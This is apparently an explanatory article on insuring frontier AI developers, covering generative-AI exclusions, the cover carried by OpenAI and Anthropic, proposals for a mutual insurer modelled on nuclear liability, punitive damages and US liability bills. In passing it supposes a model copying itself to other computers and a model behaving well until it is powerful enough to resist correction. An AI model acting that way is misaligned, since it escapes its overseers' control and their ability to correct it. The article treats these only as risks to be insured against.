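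The wording of Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI could matter to robot owners. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. A network that only steers a car seems to fall outside this definition. But some newer robots run on models that generate movements from camera images and written instructions. An insurer could argue that a movement is a response, and the owner might not learn whether the exclusion applies until after the robot has hurt someone.

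Few contracts cover AI by name. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and S&P Global reports that the start-up Testudo has launched a product for companies that face lawsuits over generative AI. CSIS puts the highest limits on such contracts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is enough to cover most chatbot mistakes, but lawsuits against AI developers already involve billions of dollars.

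Insurers have a good reason to keep limits low. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of AI deployments depend on just three model providers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, each with a $1 million limit, and the three providers split 80% of them equally. A serious fault in one provider's model could produce claims from about 2,700 of these businesses and cost the insurer up to $2.7 billion.

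Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they cannot yet bear, such as losses from a failure at the model provider. The exclusions would protect insurers, but insurers would then charge no premium for the losses that the developer is best placed to prevent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI carry

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 report in the Financial Times. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses, according to Insurance Journal. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has discussed using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers lacked the capacity to cover model providers.

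On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does match what Kalinich said a year earlier.

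Anthropic's largest known liability so far is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay the whole amount. The $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly carries would have paid only a fifth of the settlement. We can learn little about accidents from this case, though, because an insurer's safety engineers could not have prevented it.

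Contracts also determine which company bears a loss. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap what they owe their customers, which leaves the rest of a loss with the business that used the model. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). A developer with uncapped liability to its customers has more reason to prevent their losses than one that owes them at most a year's fees.

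### What carries over from cars

Several lessons from vehicles apply to frontier models. Evidence from earlier models can be a weaker guide to a new one, so an insurer should require notice before the developer releases it. The company that trains the model controls the risk, so it should bear a substantial share of the loss. Near misses also deserve attention long before any claims, as they did when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones without hurting anyone.

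The pricing method carries over much less well. An insurer can count a robotaxi's miles, but a general model has no natural unit of exposure. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, would be a poor measure because the risk depends on what they are used for. A million tokens of recipes and a million tokens of power station control software carry very different risks, and the insurer may not know which it is covering.

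Insurers also lack an obvious human baseline for frontier AI. Swiss Re could compare Waymo with half a million claims against human drivers, but nobody has a similar record of how often people cause disasters in all the tasks a general model performs. Some of the worst cases, such as a model copying itself to other computers, have no human equivalent.

The problem is worse for frontier AI because the losses could be much larger. A car crash can injure only a limited number of people, and Tesla could pay even the $243 million verdict against it. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon could cause far more harm than its maker could pay for.

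Such disasters should also be too rare for insurers to estimate their frequency by counting past ones. By the formula used earlier for deaths, an insurer would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a developer causes one less than once in 1,000 years. Five developers would take 600 years to accumulate that record, and their models change every few months.

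### What an insurer might correct

Trout's December 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could make frontier developers safer if lawmakers designed it carefully. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from an insurance mandate, but it did not fund the research.

Trout first considers what leads a developer without insurance to take too little care. The standard example is being judgment-proof, which means being unable to pay the damages it would owe. Trout tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial cover any company has assembled. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that much. Trout thought many start-ups could not, though he considered Anthropic the most likely of them to raise the money. He had expected this problem to be the main one and was surprised to find that it was not.

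Anthropic's finances have since strengthened his conclusion. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The table applies the earlier condition for care to a developer with that much money, $20 billion of cover, and a premium that again reflects a fifth of the true risk. In the third column the insurance pays first, and in the last column it pays only after the developer's own money has run out.

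| Size of the loss | What the developer weighs without insurance | With insurance that pays first | With insurance that pays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $34 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $131 billion | $135 billion | $135 billion |

Insurance that pays first makes this developer much less careful about a $10 billion accident and only 3% more careful about a $200 billion one. Insurance that pays last doesn't make it less careful about the smaller accident, but still makes it only 3% more careful about the larger one. The calculation is rough. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, and its suppliers would compete with victims for its money in a bankruptcy. But its owners would lose the value of the whole company, not just its cash, so they already have more at stake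 than the table shows.

Trout therefore looks for other reasons why developers take too little care, one of which is competition for customers. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that delaying a model could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that most measures to slow development would have to apply to the whole industry. An insurer that required the same tests of every developer would not change which developers are ahead.

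Developers have too little incentive to fund safety research, because its benefits spread to competitors. In a hypothetical example, a project costs $100 million and would reduce expected losses by $30 million at each of five developers. No single developer would pay for it, but an insurer that covered all five would save $150 million and could fund it at a profit. Developers also share a reputation, so a disaster like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would damage all of them, and the company responsible would bear only part of the harm.

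The last reason is overconfidence, which Trout considers common among the founders of young companies. Competition can favor it. If five developers each estimate the danger of a new kind of model, the one that underestimates it most is likely to release first. An underwriter who loses money when the estimate is wrong can provide a second opinion.

This matters most for very large accidents that harm people who are not customers. A developer whose model often gives wrong answers will lose business, and it sees enough errors to learn from them. If the model could help someone carry out a rare attack on a power grid, the developer would neither lose business nor learn from the attack until it happened. Existing insurance contracts almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured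 against catastrophes caused by AI, so compulsory cover for them would change more than any other insurance requirement.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Lawmakers could require every AI company to carry a modest amount of insurance for ordinary claims, much as states require of drivers. Trout considers this the worse option. It would add moral hazard for small accidents, where he finds few problems to correct. Insurers competing for the business could also repeat the mistakes of cyber insurance, where a strict inspection could drive a customer to a rival.

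His preferred mandate would apply to a few major developers and cover only catastrophic harm. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Each member would have a reason to care how its competitors behave, because it would help pay for their accidents. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive that insured only its owner, because such a company brings in no outside money or judgment. This would rule out the arrangement that OpenAI has reportedly discussed.

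*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Dattani works for AIUC too, so this is not independent support for Trout's idea.

Both proposals draw on the insurance of American nuclear plants. In the 1950s, private insurers pooled their money but could offer only $60 million of liability cover per plant. Power companies would not build on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy the private cover and added $500 million of government cover above it.

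Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, that comes to

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

The operators' liability then ends, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. After a major accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault.

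Operators keep most of this money until an accident happens, so nobody has to set aside $15 billion in advance. AI developers could do the same. Five of them could each promise $3 billion, which is about 2% of the money Anthropic had on hand.

Other features would be harder to copy. Many nuclear operators were local monopolies that lost nothing by sharing safety information. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would not want a rival's engineers to investigate their incidents. A mutual could hire its own inspectors and keep their findings secret, but its members would learn less from one another. An agreement among competitors to delay new products might also break antitrust law unless Congress allowed it.

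The cap on liability is a more serious problem. In earlier work Trout argued that AI developers should face strict but limited liability for certain catastrophes. With a cap of $20 billion, a developer that owned $131 billion would take into account only $20 billion of a $200 billion loss. If it insured the $20 billion and its premium reflected a fifth of the risk, it would take into account only $4 billion. A cap made sense for nuclear power because few power companies would build plants without one. AI developers are already building, so a cap would remove most of their incentive to be careful and have little benefit.

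### How much could a premium change?

An assessment cited by CSIS supports Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing AI risk. It found that generative AI failed outright on three of nine standard criteria for insurability: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer knows compared with the customer. Trout and colleagues agree that ordinary actuarial methods will not work. By their figures, the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months, so within a year agents handle tasks about eight times as long as those that led to the previous year's claims. They would base prices on test results instead.

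Trout answers the objection partly with case studies of how insurers have priced other catastrophes, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. This is a fair reply, since the alternative to a rough price is usually no price. But underwriters don't yet have a test that can show whether the yearly chance of a $20 billion claim is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The pure premium would be $20 million in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

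Even the correct premium might not make a developer much more careful. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. A pure premium of $20 million is less than three hours' revenue. If a month of extra testing halved the risk, it would save Anthropic $10 million a year in premium, but delaying a major model by a month could cost it far more in sales.

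Loadings would raise the premium without strengthening the incentive to be careful. If an insurer set aside $20 billion of capital for this one risk and its investors wanted a 10% return, the customer would pay about $2 billion a year. Halving the chance of a disaster would still lower the premium by only $10 million. This is another reason to have members pay after an accident, as nuclear operators do.

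Insurers could probably achieve more through the conditions they set than through pricing. If the law barred a developer from releasing a model without cover, an insurer could refuse cover until the developer ran certain tests or improved its security. Cyber insurers had more success with requirements than with discounts, and an AI developer would have more at stake. But the insurer would need enough expertise to choose good conditions, and most people with that expertise work for the developers.

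### Losses beyond any insurer

The capital behind all US property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion. A $1 trillion disaster would use up more than 90% of it, leaving little to pay for house fires and car crashes. Insurers would limit their coverage to prevent this, and someone else would have to pay for losses above those limits.

A smaller disaster could still cause wide damage if insurers withdrew cover in response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers similarly pulled out. They suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money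 if a specified disaster happens. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal layer of cover modelled on the nuclear system.

A free backstop would make developers less careful, because taxpayers would carry the largest losses. Trout has proposed that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk, including for disasters too large for private insurers to cover. This would work like a tax on dangerous development, and the government could spend the money on safety. Officials would face the same pricing problem as insurers, but they would not need to hold capital or satisfy investors.

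Insurance could not pay out after human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Anthropic states in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover such a risk, but expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce it as well. That is plausible for better security, which makes a model harder to steal for any purpose. It is less convincing if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because insurers might see no smaller accidents beforehand.

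Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed a way to charge for harm that no court could ever compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability, and for punitive damages when an accident shows that something much worse could have happened. Suppose a decision to release a model creates a 1% chance of a moderate accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion and leave nobody able to sue. The expected cost of the disaster is

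$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million

To make the developer weigh that cost, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the moderate accident, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. (These numbers are invented.) The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for the damage.

The idea requires a judge or jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. If two experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, one could recommend punitive damages of $10 billion and the other $100 million. The idea also works only if moderate accidents happen before the disaster and have the same causes. The law would have to change too, since American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

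Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, preferably with coverage that starts only after all their assets are exhausted, as in the last column of the earlier table. Victims of a disaster would still receive the extra money from the insurance.

### Liability first, then insurance

Liability insurance can reward a developer for preventing harm only if the developer would have to pay for that harm. If victims of an AI-assisted attack could not successfully sue the developer, its insurer would expect few claims and charge little, however dangerous the model was.

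American politicians have moved towards stronger liability. The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which will lead to disputes over who pays, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat later circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

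These proposals centre on lawsuits and government powers, and compulsory insurance for catastrophes does not appear to be a main provision of any of them. State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois focus instead on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports would help insurers as well as regulators. CSIS wants a national incident database for the same reason, and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on.

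An insurance mandate could also weaken direct regulation, an objection Trout discusses in his article. Developers might argue that they do not need government inspectors if an insurer already inspects them. Nuclear power is evidence against that argument, because its insurers and the industry's own inspection body work alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so if Congress relied on insurance instead of inspection, a developer might face no public inspector. A mandate therefore seems safer as an addition to rules on testing and security than as a replacement for them.

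Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability law. They sometimes lobby for safety, as car insurers did for airbags, but they can also save money by making it harder for victims to win in court, and APCIA has backed Tesla's appeal in the Florida case. A mutual owned by AI developers would have even more reason to seek a cap on liability, and caps are hard to remove once an industry has them. In 2024, for example, Congress extended the nuclear liability system, including its cap, until 2065.
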